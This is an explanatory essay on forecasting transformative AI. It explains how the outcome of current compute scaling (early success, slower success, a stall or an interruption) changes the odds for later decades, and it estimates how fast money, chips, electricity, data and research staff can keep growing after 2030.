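# Correlated AI timelines: how the outcome of current scaling changes the odds of transformative AI in later decades

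## Why the next few years matter to forecasts for later decades

A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone usually gives the probability that it will happen by various years, such as 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2045. Many recent forecasts put a large share of the probability on the next few years and spread the rest over several decades, so that a single year around 2029 gets far more than a single year around 2045. The forecasters argue that AI companies are increasing their inputs (chips, money, researchers) at a rate nobody can sustain for long, and that the outcome of this burst will change the odds for every later year.

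### The terms

The milestone in most of what follows is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The bar is higher than it sounds. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. An assistant that saved every office worker an hour a day would be a huge product and wouldn't count. AI that took over most scientific research, and remade the economy as thoroughly as steam power and factories did, would. (Several of the authors below forecast "artificial general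 intelligence", or AGI, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.)

Current scaling means improving deep-learning systems built on large language models mainly by adding computing power, data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (March 2025, updated October 2026). OpenAI made a coding model that could solve simple problems, then used 100,000 times as much computing power to train an improved version. The model solved harder problems as the computing power increased. Todd argues that a lot of AI progress is closer to engineering than to intellectual breakthrough, because models get better when developers do much more of the same.

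Compute is the computing power used to train AI models, experiment on them or run them. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Todd estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these rates imply that effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year.

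Growth like that is easier to describe in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold, and half of one is roughly threefold. Growth of twelvefold a year is a bit more than one order of magnitude annually, and five years of it would multiply effective compute by about 250,000.

### Constant and changing hazard rates

The hazard rate is the probability that something arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived earlier. It can be high even for a year in which arrival is unlikely overall. For example, a 105-year-old has a very high chance of dying within the year, yet few deaths happen at 105 because few people live that long.

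The simplest forecast has a constant hazard rate, which means that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If the rate is 5 percent a year, the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If it doesn't arrive in those ten years, the chance for the next ten is still about 40 percent, because under this forecast a decade without arrival doesn't change the yearly rate.

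Another forecaster might have a hazard rate that rises and then falls. It is 4, 8, 10, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 percent over the first ten years, and 2 percent a year after that. Both sets of numbers are invented to show the difference in shape.

| | Constant 5% a year | Rising, then falling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within the first 5 years | 23% | 32% |
| Chance in years 6–10, if not before | 23% | 12% |
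| Chance within the first 10 years | 40% | 40% |
| Chance in years 11–20, if not before | 40% | 18% |

These two forecasters give the same odds of transformative AI within ten years. But if it hasn't arrived by then, one still gives a 40 percent chance that it will arrive in the following ten years, while the other has dropped to 18 percent. Anyone planning for the 2040s needs to know which forecaster is closer to right.

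### Why the rate might fall

One reason is that growth in the inputs to AI must slow, because anything that grows several-fold a year soon runs into limits on money, chips and electric power. Suppose that some unknown amount of effective compute would be enough to produce transformative AI, and that this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range measured in orders of magnitude. If growth slows from one order of magnitude a year to a fifth of one, the chance of crossing the threshold in a given year also falls to about a fifth of what it was.

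The other reason would apply even if the inputs never slowed. Scaling up is a kind of experiment on how hard the problem is, and the results ought to change the forecaster's mind. Say she gives even odds to two possibilities: the problem is fairly easy and the hazard rate is 10 percent a year, or it is hard and the rate is 1 percent. Her average for the first year is 5.5 percent. If ten years go by without success, the easy case starts to look doubtful. Its probability falls from 50 percent to about 28, and her hazard rate for year eleven falls to about 3.5 percent. Nothing in the world slowed down in this example; she just learned something. (Results can push the other way as well. Systems that came very close to the goal would raise her odds for the years right after.)

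Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, reasoned in much this way in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue between three forecasters that Habryka set up in November 2023. Their median estimates of the time until AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 for Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and 40 for Erdil. Yet Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that, thirty years on, a model based on compute would turn out to have captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would agree with Cotra if he were sure of that model, but that his timelines got "substantially longer" if it was importantly wrong, because he saw no other clear path from existing systems to AGI. So a good part of his disagreement with Cotra came from the 50 percent chance he gave to scaling not being the route to AGI.

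Cotra objected to how Erdil had divided up the routes. She said "compute scaling" is a broad category, ranging from agents built from language models to simulated evolution, so it should either be split into several routes or given more weight as a whole. If she's right, disappointing results from language models would count against only one of those routes, and the hazard rate would fall less sharply than Erdil's wording suggests.

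### Where "this decade or bust" comes from

The slogan dates from 2024, but the argument is older. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, why anyone should expect AI to become reliable enough to speed up AI research. Shulman answered, broadly, that the inputs were scaling up. Drawing on Epoch's data, he said that the compute behind machine-learning systems had grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude since the early 1950s, with a little over half of that growth before 2010 and the rest since. He argued that the field was moving through possible levels of input about four times as fast as it had for most of its history, so this period had "a very elevated chance of AI per year".

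Shulman then described how to turn that into a probability. He set the low end at the compute of a fruit fly living for one minute, which is probably too little for AGI. He set the high end at a brute-force rerun of evolution, because he found it very implausible that researchers couldn't do better. In the 2000s he would have spread his belief fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, then lowered his odds for the next five or ten years because nothing he could see looked close. By 2023 he expected the current scale-up to cover something like half of the remaining orders of magnitude in about ten years. A forecaster who spreads belief evenly over them has to put about half of it on those ten years, assuming AI arrives at all. Shulman was explaining why near-term odds should be high, but the same arithmetic gives low odds afterwards, since the other half of the probability belongs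 to orders of magnitude that would take much longer to cross.

Kokotajlo and Cotra shared this view in the dialogue later that year. As Habryka summarised it, companies could still scale a lot by buying more of the compute on the market, but within a few years further growth would require speeding up the whole semiconductor supply chain. Although they agreed that this slowdown was coming, Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before it, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after.

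The catchphrase "this decade or bust" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, has an addendum titled "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust" (OOMs are orders of magnitude). OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial interest in the subject. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), found the series useful but warned that it relies heavily on speculation and projection.

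By AGI, Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He writes that he used to distrust short timelines, because piling so much probability onto one decade looked like the old mistake of thinking one's own time is special. Ignorance about what AGI takes seemed to call for a smeared-out forecast. He changed his mind when he decided that the smearing should be over orders of magnitude of effective compute, not over years. In its heyday Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. He expected about 5 in four years, and more than 10 over the 2020s. (His figure includes spending and algorithms as well as chips, so the comparison flatters the present somewhat.)

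He argues that this decade is unusual because it uses up gains that can come only once. Spending on computing clusters can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions or a trillion, but after that it can't grow much faster than the economy. At 2 percent a year, another tenfold increase would take more than a century. Chipmakers can gain from specialising their chips for AI, but only once. Algorithms will keep improving, but more slowly when most of the talented people already work on them, though he calls this the most uncertain part. If the scale-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, Situational Awareness concludes, "it might be a long way out."

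Aschenbrenner is more careful in his text than in his title. He allows that reasonable people can disagree about the median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. He insists only that the modal year, the single most likely one, should fall late in this decade. A forecaster can agree with him about the mode and still put most of the probability after 2030.

Patel more or less did so a year later. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he gave dates at which he would take an even bet, including 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human does, in any white-collar work. He then repeated the slogan and corrected it: "Not really bust, more like lower marginal probability per year". The correction matters because a hazard rate of 3 percent a year, though low beside the peak that these authors have in mind, still adds up to a 26 percent chance over ten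 years.

Patel's reasons were similar to Aschenbrenner's. Training compute had grown more than fourfold a year, and he argued that limits on chips, power and the share of the economy going into training would each stop that growth from continuing past the decade. Progress after 2030 would have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easy gains, "at least under the deep learning paradigm". He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The hazard rate rises to a peak and then declines, with a long tail of late dates, which fits his claim fairly well.

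Todd argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive while the compute and labour going into developing it are growing fastest, so he doubts the natural assumption that AGI is about equally likely to arrive in each coming five-year period. As of October 2026, he expected that growth to last until at least 2028 and then probably to hit bottlenecks. AI could overcome them by earning enough to pay for its own next round of training, or by doing enough research to make up for a shortage of human researchers. If AI capable of contributing to AI research hasn't come before 2028–2032, he writes, the yearly probability of getting it "decreases substantially". He adds that progress would slow gradually.

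The milestone in that sentence is well short of transformative AI, and on a loose reading AI has already reached it. Todd's 80,000 Hours article cites an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. His argument needs a stronger reading, in which AI contributes enough to offset the slowing growth in chips and people. The same forecasters' modelling suggests that a twentyfold boost to coding would noticeably speed up AI progress, and they project that boost for 2028 by extending the current trend.

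## Separating "not yet" from "scaling has failed"

If a forecaster learns at the end of 2030 only that transformative AI hasn't arrived, every later period becomes more likely than it looked before. Lowering the odds of a later period takes the additional news that scaling has failed, meaning that companies kept adding compute but the systems stopped getting closer to the goal. Todd's warning that the yearly odds fall after 2028–2032 is easy to misread as "if it isn't here by 2030, it's decades away", which skips this distinction.

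### Why non-arrival raises the odds of later periods

Take any period that lies wholly after 2030, such as 2031–2040. If transformative AI arrives in that decade, it can't also have arrived by 2030. So the probability that it "arrives in 2031–2040 and not before" is simply the probability that it arrives in 2031–2040, and the ordinary rule for conditional probability gives:

P(arrives 2031–2040, given not by 2030) = P(arrives 2031–2040) ÷ P(not by 2030)

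The divisor is a probability, so it is at most 1, and dividing a later period's probability by it can't make that probability smaller. The probability stays the same only if the forecaster gave no chance to early arrival or to the later period. The divisor is the same for every later period and for "never", so their probabilities all go up in the same proportion.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by US presidential term. Kokotajlo gives 28 percent to the current term, 35 percent to 2029–2033, 13 percent to 2033–2037, and 24 percent to everything later. If this AI doesn't exist by January 2029, the probabilities rise to 49 percent (35 ÷ 72) for 2029–2033 and 18 percent (13 ÷ 72) for 2033–2037. If it still doesn't exist by the end of the 2029–2033 term, the probability for 2033–2037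 rises to 35 percent (13 ÷ 37). That is nearly triple the original 13 percent, though the only new information is that the AI hasn't arrived.

People are bad at updating on a search that hasn't succeeded yet. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students about a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk, equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The easy solution is to treat the missing 20 percent as two extra locked drawers, which makes ten equally likely places. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places are left. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6, while the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 8 in 10 to 4 in 6. Only 12 of 61 students got both directions right, and nobody who had to give numbers got them right. Many treated one of the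 two probabilities as a fixed property of the desk.

Falk and colleagues also describe an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may search the same one twice. Each failure lowers her chance of success on the next try, because she can't rule out any drawer and has more reason to doubt that the letter is in any of them. That chance starts at 10 percent and falls to about 8.8 percent after four failures. This falling hazard rate doesn't contradict the identity. Before she began, the chance that she would first find the letter on her fifth try was only 5.9 percent, because she might have found it sooner. Four failures raised that figure to 8.8 percent, even though her chance of success per try had fallen.

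### Four outcomes

A forecaster's view of the 2030s should depend on which of four outcomes she sees in 2030. Early success means that transformative AI has arrived. Slower success means that current scaling still works and will produce transformative AI, but needs more effective compute than companies could assemble by 2030. This includes cases where growth in compute has slowed because chip factories take years to build. In a stall, compute and spending keep rising but capabilities stop improving enough to reach transformative AI. In an interruption, something outside the technology, such as a pause, a war or a financial crash, cuts the growth in compute or training.

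Todd's planning scenarios at 80,000 Hours are close to the first three. He gives very roughly 40 percent to a fast scenario, 30 percent to a medium one in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, including a long scenario that resembles a stall. His estimates are conditional on the absence of "a major pause", so they exclude at least that kind of interruption. He says they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

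Other published scenarios sort futures by how fast AI progresses, not by what sets the pace. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a future called "Progress Stalls", in which the best AI of 2030 is about as capable as that of 2025. Progress could stall because existing methods hit fundamental limits, or because investment dries up, the public turns cautious or policy gets in the way. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. This suits officials who want to know what AI will be like in 2030, but it's a problem for anyone forecasting the decade after, because investment can return without removing a fundamental limit. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate such a limit with passenger aircraft, which got faster from 1930 to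 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The main thing to check is whether the inputs kept growing.

| Outcome | Compute and spending | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Early success | Kept growing | Reached the goal |
| Slower success | Kept growing, perhaps more slowly | Still improving about as fast as the inputs would predict |
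| Stall | Kept growing | Fell behind the inputs, at least on the tasks that matter |
| Interruption | Cut from outside | Slowed after the cut |

Disappointing results are weak evidence about scaling unless they follow a large increase in compute, such as a hundredfold one. Many observers have already missed this once, concluding that scaling had run out when AI companies seemed to stop making their pretraining runs much bigger (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). The news site Transformer argued that the companies hadn't yet tried the larger runs that would test this. OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips, and a training run of 10²⁷ calculations would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. On this account there was "a pause, not a halt". Later evidence is consistent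 with that account. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's Mythos model came out well ahead of trend, and the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run.

Judging from outputs alone is risky even when the data are good. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They did this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. A curve like theirs can't distinguish a stall from a shortage of chips. The slowdown it implied hadn't appeared by October, when 80,000 Hours reported that time horizons were doubling every four months, compared with every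 seven before 2024.

A better test compares the outputs with what the inputs would predict. In the model set out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. So if compute growth halved and the doubling time went from four months to eight, that would be what slower inputs predict, and no sign of a stall. If the doubling time went to two years, a stall would be a much better explanation. (The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute, and it rules out AI speeding up research enough to break that link.)

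METR made this kind of comparison in 2026, though for a speed-up. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up as of October. It needed the data on inputs to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

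Progress can also stall on some kinds of tasks while continuing on others. In Todd's long scenario, models get much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do the long, ill-defined work that would transform an economy. Scores on tidy coding problems could keep rising during such a stall. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has so far found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite, which counts against a stall. But the models started from a lower level on messy work, and METR's messier tasks are probably still much tidier than most jobs.

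A stall in AI capabilities can eventually cut AI funding. In Todd's account, once AI has automated the tasks it can do, revenue stops growing, free models catch up, profit margins shrink, and investment becomes much harder to increase. By 2033, this might look just like a financial crash that hit a technology that was still improving. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would have to check whether capabilities fell behind before funding did or only afterwards.

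None of this should take many years to notice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) detected a doubling in the pace of progress in simulated benchmark scores about three months after it began. A slowdown could take longer to detect, and finding its cause would presumably take longer still.

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that a stall has not begun. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Capabilities have also kept up. In the OECD's stall scenario, the best AI in mid-2030 completes four-hour software tasks about half the time. By September 2026, the best models were already completing tasks of more than 16 hours at that rate in METR's tests, though METR uses a slightly different mix of tasks. A stall could still start in 2028.

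### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster leaves interruptions aside and gives early success 40 percent, slower success 25 percent and a stall 35 percent. After slower success, she thinks there's an 80 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in 2031–2040. After a stall she says 20 percent, to allow for methods other than current scaling. (The numbers are invented.)

Early success adds nothing to the probability for 2031–2040, because transformative AI would already have arrived. So her probability today that it arrives in that decade is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.27.

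| What she knows | Chance of arrival in 2031–2040 |
|---|---|
| Today's knowledge | 27% |
| Not by 2030, and nothing else | 45% |
| Not by 2030, and scaling works but needs longer | 80% |
| Not by 2030, and scaling has stalled | 20% |

The 45 percent is 27 ÷ 60. It goes up even though non-arrival is bad news for scaling and raises the probability of a stall from 35 percent to 58. Her chance of arrival by 2040 has fallen from 67 percent to 45, much as the chance of finding the letter anywhere in the desk fell while the chance of finding it in the next drawer rose.

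In practice, she'll have four years of results to consider by then, as well as the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived. The 45 percent is an average of the 80 percent for slower success and the 20 percent for a stall, weighted by how likely she then thinks each one is. To end up below today's 27 percent, she would have to be more than 88 percent sure of a stall. That would take evidence at least 5.4 times as likely in a stall as in slower success. A couple of disappointing model releases probably wouldn't be enough, but several years of growing compute with little improvement might be.

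### Three claims that people run together

"This decade or bust" can mean at least three things, and they can be true or false separately.

The weakest claim is that the hazard rate falls after 2030. In the example, a 40 percent chance over the four years 2027–2030 is about 12 percent a year, and a 45 percent chance over the following ten years is about 6 percent a year. So the yearly rate halves, although the probability for the decade as a whole rose from 27 percent to 45. The rate can fall without a stall if the inputs grow more slowly or the forecaster comes to doubt the method. Even great commercial success would barely change when input growth slows, according to a comment on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, because scaling faster takes exponentially more money.

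The hazard rate wouldn't fall if AI in 2030 were close to the goal and speeding up its own development. In Kokotajlo's numbers, the rate rises before it falls. If the AI hasn't arrived earlier, he puts its chance of arriving at 28 percent for what was left of the current presidential term, 49 percent for the 2029–2033 term, and 35 percent for the term after that.

A stronger claim is that a stall makes later arrival less likely than it looks today. That is true in the example, where a stall lowers the probability for 2031–2040 from 27 percent to 20, but not in general. Learning of a stall rules out slower success, which lowers the odds for the 2030s, but it also rules out early success, which raises them. With the example's weights, the claim holds only if the chance of arrival in the 2030s after a stall is below 80 × 25 ÷ (40 + 25), or about 31 percent. A forecaster who is much more confident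 in the near term might give early success 60 percent, slower success 10 and a stall 30. Because she expects the AI to arrive earlier, her probability today for 2031–2040 is only 14 percent, and a stall would raise it to 20.

The effect of a stall can also differ from one decade to the next. With the original weights, if the same 80 and 20 percent chances apply in each later decade that begins without transformative AI, the probability that it arrives in 2041–2050 is 9.6 percent today and 16 percent after a stall. The same stall lowers the probability for the 2030s, so bad news about scaling doesn't necessarily make transformative AI less likely in every later decade.

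The remaining claim is that a stall makes later arrival less likely than slower success does. The chance of arrival in the 2030s is 20 percent after a stall and 80 percent after slower success. That ordering assumes only that a method known to be working will probably produce transformative AI sooner than one nobody has found yet, which is hard to dispute for the 2030s. The ordering eventually reverses, and on the same assumptions the chance of arrival in the 2050s is about 13 percent after a stall and 3 percent after slower success, because after slower success the AI would nearly always have arrived already.

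Patel corrects the slogan to "lower marginal probability per year", which is a claim about the hazard rate. Aschenbrenner warns that AGI might be a long way off if the scale-up doesn't produce it. His warning is closer to a claim about a stall, and it applies only if the scale-up has actually happened.

### Why an interruption is different

Suppose a war or a treaty stops the growth of compute in 2028, well below the level companies had planned for 2030. The forecaster learns that the compute reached by then wasn't enough, but not whether the 2030 level would have been. Most of her reasons for expecting success at that level still hold, so she should mainly move her dates back.

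As an extreme case, suppose all progress freezes from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 and then continues exactly as it would have. The 40 percent that the worked example gave to 2027–2030 moves to 2031–2034. The years 2035–2040 get the probability originally given to 2031–2036, which is about 16 percent if the 27 percent for 2031–2040 is spread evenly. The total for 2031–2040 is then about 56 percent, compared with 20 percent after a stall. The AI of 2030 falls short of transformative in both cases, but the forecast after the freeze is nearly three times as high.

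*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the risk of catastrophe rather than the date of arrival, similarly assumes that compute stays constant during a 12-month pause and that development then follows its earlier path. Real interruptions are messier. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of the factories that make leading AI chips, but 80,000 Hours points out that companies could keep using the chips they already had, new factories in the United States might restore supply within a couple of years, and the conflict might prompt governments to spend massively on AI. A crash could do more lasting damage. Ord suggests that by 2035 a burst bubble might have eliminated the overextended companies that now lead the field, and their replacements might not scale up at the old rate.

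There's also an argument that a crash would reflect AI's own limits rather than an outside shock. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, argues that signs of a bubble are evidence against near-term AGI, because generative AI isn't making a profit and can't do much that businesses find valuable. The claim about business value now looks weak, since 80,000 Hours puts revenue from frontier AI at about $100 billion a year, after more than four years of growing over threefold annually. But the logic holds. If investors fled because customers had stopped finding new uses for better models, the crash would be the result of a stall, and the forecaster should treat it as evidence of a stall. If they fled because interest rates had doubled while revenue was still climbing, she should mostly just push her dates back.

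A pause could even be evidence that scaling works. If governments halted training because the latest systems were frighteningly capable, they would delay transformative AI but also give people reason to think it was close.

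## How fast compute, spending and research staff can grow after 2030

Growth in compute will slow even if no war or treaty interrupts it. A forecaster can estimate the slowdown by asking how fast each input has been growing, what will limit it next, and when. The scarcest input then limits how fast total compute can grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used roughly this method in April 2025. It combined growth in chip production with improvements in the chips themselves, and projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that compute tripled in 2025, so even a careful forecast of this kind can be too low from the start.

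| Input | Recent growth | What limits it next | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Capital spending up about 70% a year | Investors' willingness to fund it | 2026–2028 |
| Chips | New capacity up 2.5-fold a year | Machines for making chips | 2028–2029 |
| Electricity | AI's power capacity up 2.2-fold a year | Power plants and grid connections | 2028–2030 |
| Data | Fast, for tasks with checkable answers | Slow feedback on messier tasks | Already starting |
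| Research staff | Up 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year | Supply of talented people | Early 2030s |

### Money

Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings and equipment, which for the big cloud companies now largely means data centres and their chips. At Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it has been growing about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI, while cash from their operations has grown 23 percent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, and it now has. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) puts the five companies' latest quarterly spending at $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated.

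From now on, the companies will have to draw down savings, borrow, or sell shares. Investors have been willing to fund them so far. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet also arranged an $84.75 billion share sale in June, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) took as a sign that Alphabet had no better option.

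By autumn, investors were getting nervous. The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times story. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reported. These are signs of an earlier slowdown, perhaps in 2027 or 2028.

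The companies' plans suggest a later slowdown. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. He thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. That would be about 37 percent growth, roughly half the recent rate. Including SpaceX, which plans to increase its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, raises growth to about 56 percent. So spending growth would probably ease a little in 2027 even if every company stuck to its plans.

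Some of this spending is already under contract. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Anthropic, a far smaller company, disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments in a November filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. These contracts should sustain orders for a few years, but Anthropic can't honour its commitments unless its revenue keeps multiplying or investors make up the difference.

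Revenue growth is the best reason to expect the slowdown to come later. Todd's 80,000 Hours article puts annual growth in frontier AI revenue at 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. At the latest rate, annual revenue would grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion in under a year and a half.

Spending is also approaching the limit that Aschenbrenner described, the size of the economy. A trillion dollars is a little under 1 percent of world output. If capital spending reached that level in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would equal nearly 8 percent of today's world output by 2030.

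### Chips

Chip supply is probably the tighter limit after 2028. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Part of that growth came from AI chips taking over factory capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures all the leading AI chips. TSMC used to devote most of its advanced capacity to phones, but Todd estimates that AI chips already use around half of it. After one more doubling they would use all of it, and their production could then grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that those factories need to print the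 finest patterns on a chip.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that ASML could make about 70 EUV machines a year, rising to a little over 100 by the end of the decade. He said chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so they would have about 700 by 2030. By his figures, it takes about 3.5 machines to make enough chips each year for one gigawatt of data centres, so 700 machines could supply 200 gigawatts a year if they made nothing but AI chips. Going from 275 machines to 700 in five years is growth of about 20 percent a year.

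Todd uses the same 20 percent as a possible ceiling on the growth of chip production from 2029, partly on Dylan Patel's authority. He adds that chips get about 30 percent better each year, so compute would grow by about 56 percent a year (1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56). At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take about five years, compared with about two at the recent rate, which he puts at a tripling every year.

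Growth in the world's total compute will slow less suddenly than growth in chip production, because old chips stay in use. Suppose annual chip production, adjusted for quality, has been growing 2.5-fold a year and its growth suddenly drops to 1.56-fold. If no old chips retire, total compute still grows about 94 percent in the first year, 75 percent in the second and 67 percent in the third. A forecaster who applies Todd's 50 percent from the first year of the slowdown therefore underestimates growth in that year.

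Recent news from ASML suggests a somewhat later slowdown than Dylan Patel described. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). In October its chief executive said that even this wouldn't fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to exceed 30 percent in 2028 (dpa-AFX, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). Some customers already want to order machines for 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

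Better chips could also help more than Todd's 30 percent implies. In the year to November 2026, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The second measure includes memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot when hundreds of chips run one model. It's less clear how much this helps with training.

### Electricity, data and research staff

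Electricity looks like a serious but more flexible limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that AI data centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. It expects annual growth in capacity to slow from 3.4-fold historically to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. If chips also deliver about 30 percent more compute per watt each year, compute would still be growing by around 60 percent a year in 2031, close to Todd's figure.

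Growth in compute also requires more electricity. Todd calculates that AI chips will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028 if sales merely hold steady, and that another tenfold increase would take at least 40 percent. The United States could build that many power plants, but permits and a shortage of skilled workers might slow construction.

Growth in training data is harder to project. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, a company can have its model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them. The supply of training data therefore grows with compute. But some of the recent gains came from moving compute into this kind of reinforcement learning, which went from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half. From now on, the compute used for it can grow only about as fast as total training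 compute. Kokotajlo makes the same point in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

For messier tasks, such as running a business, the feedback takes longer and is less reliable. AI graders can supply some of it. If they aren't good enough, companies might need to collect data from real workplaces for years, and buying more chips wouldn't speed that up much.

Research staff have grown quickly too. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, roughly 1.8-fold a year, though these figures include sales and other non-research staff. Across the whole field, the number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress in algorithms needs a workforce that keeps growing. A workforce that doubled every two years would be 32 times as large after a decade. Todd expects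 this growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI takes over the work.

### Why bigger projects take longer

Lead time is the time between planning a project and putting it to use. Epoch AI estimated how lead time rises with the value of the compute a single AI company wants.

| What the company has to do | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
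| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

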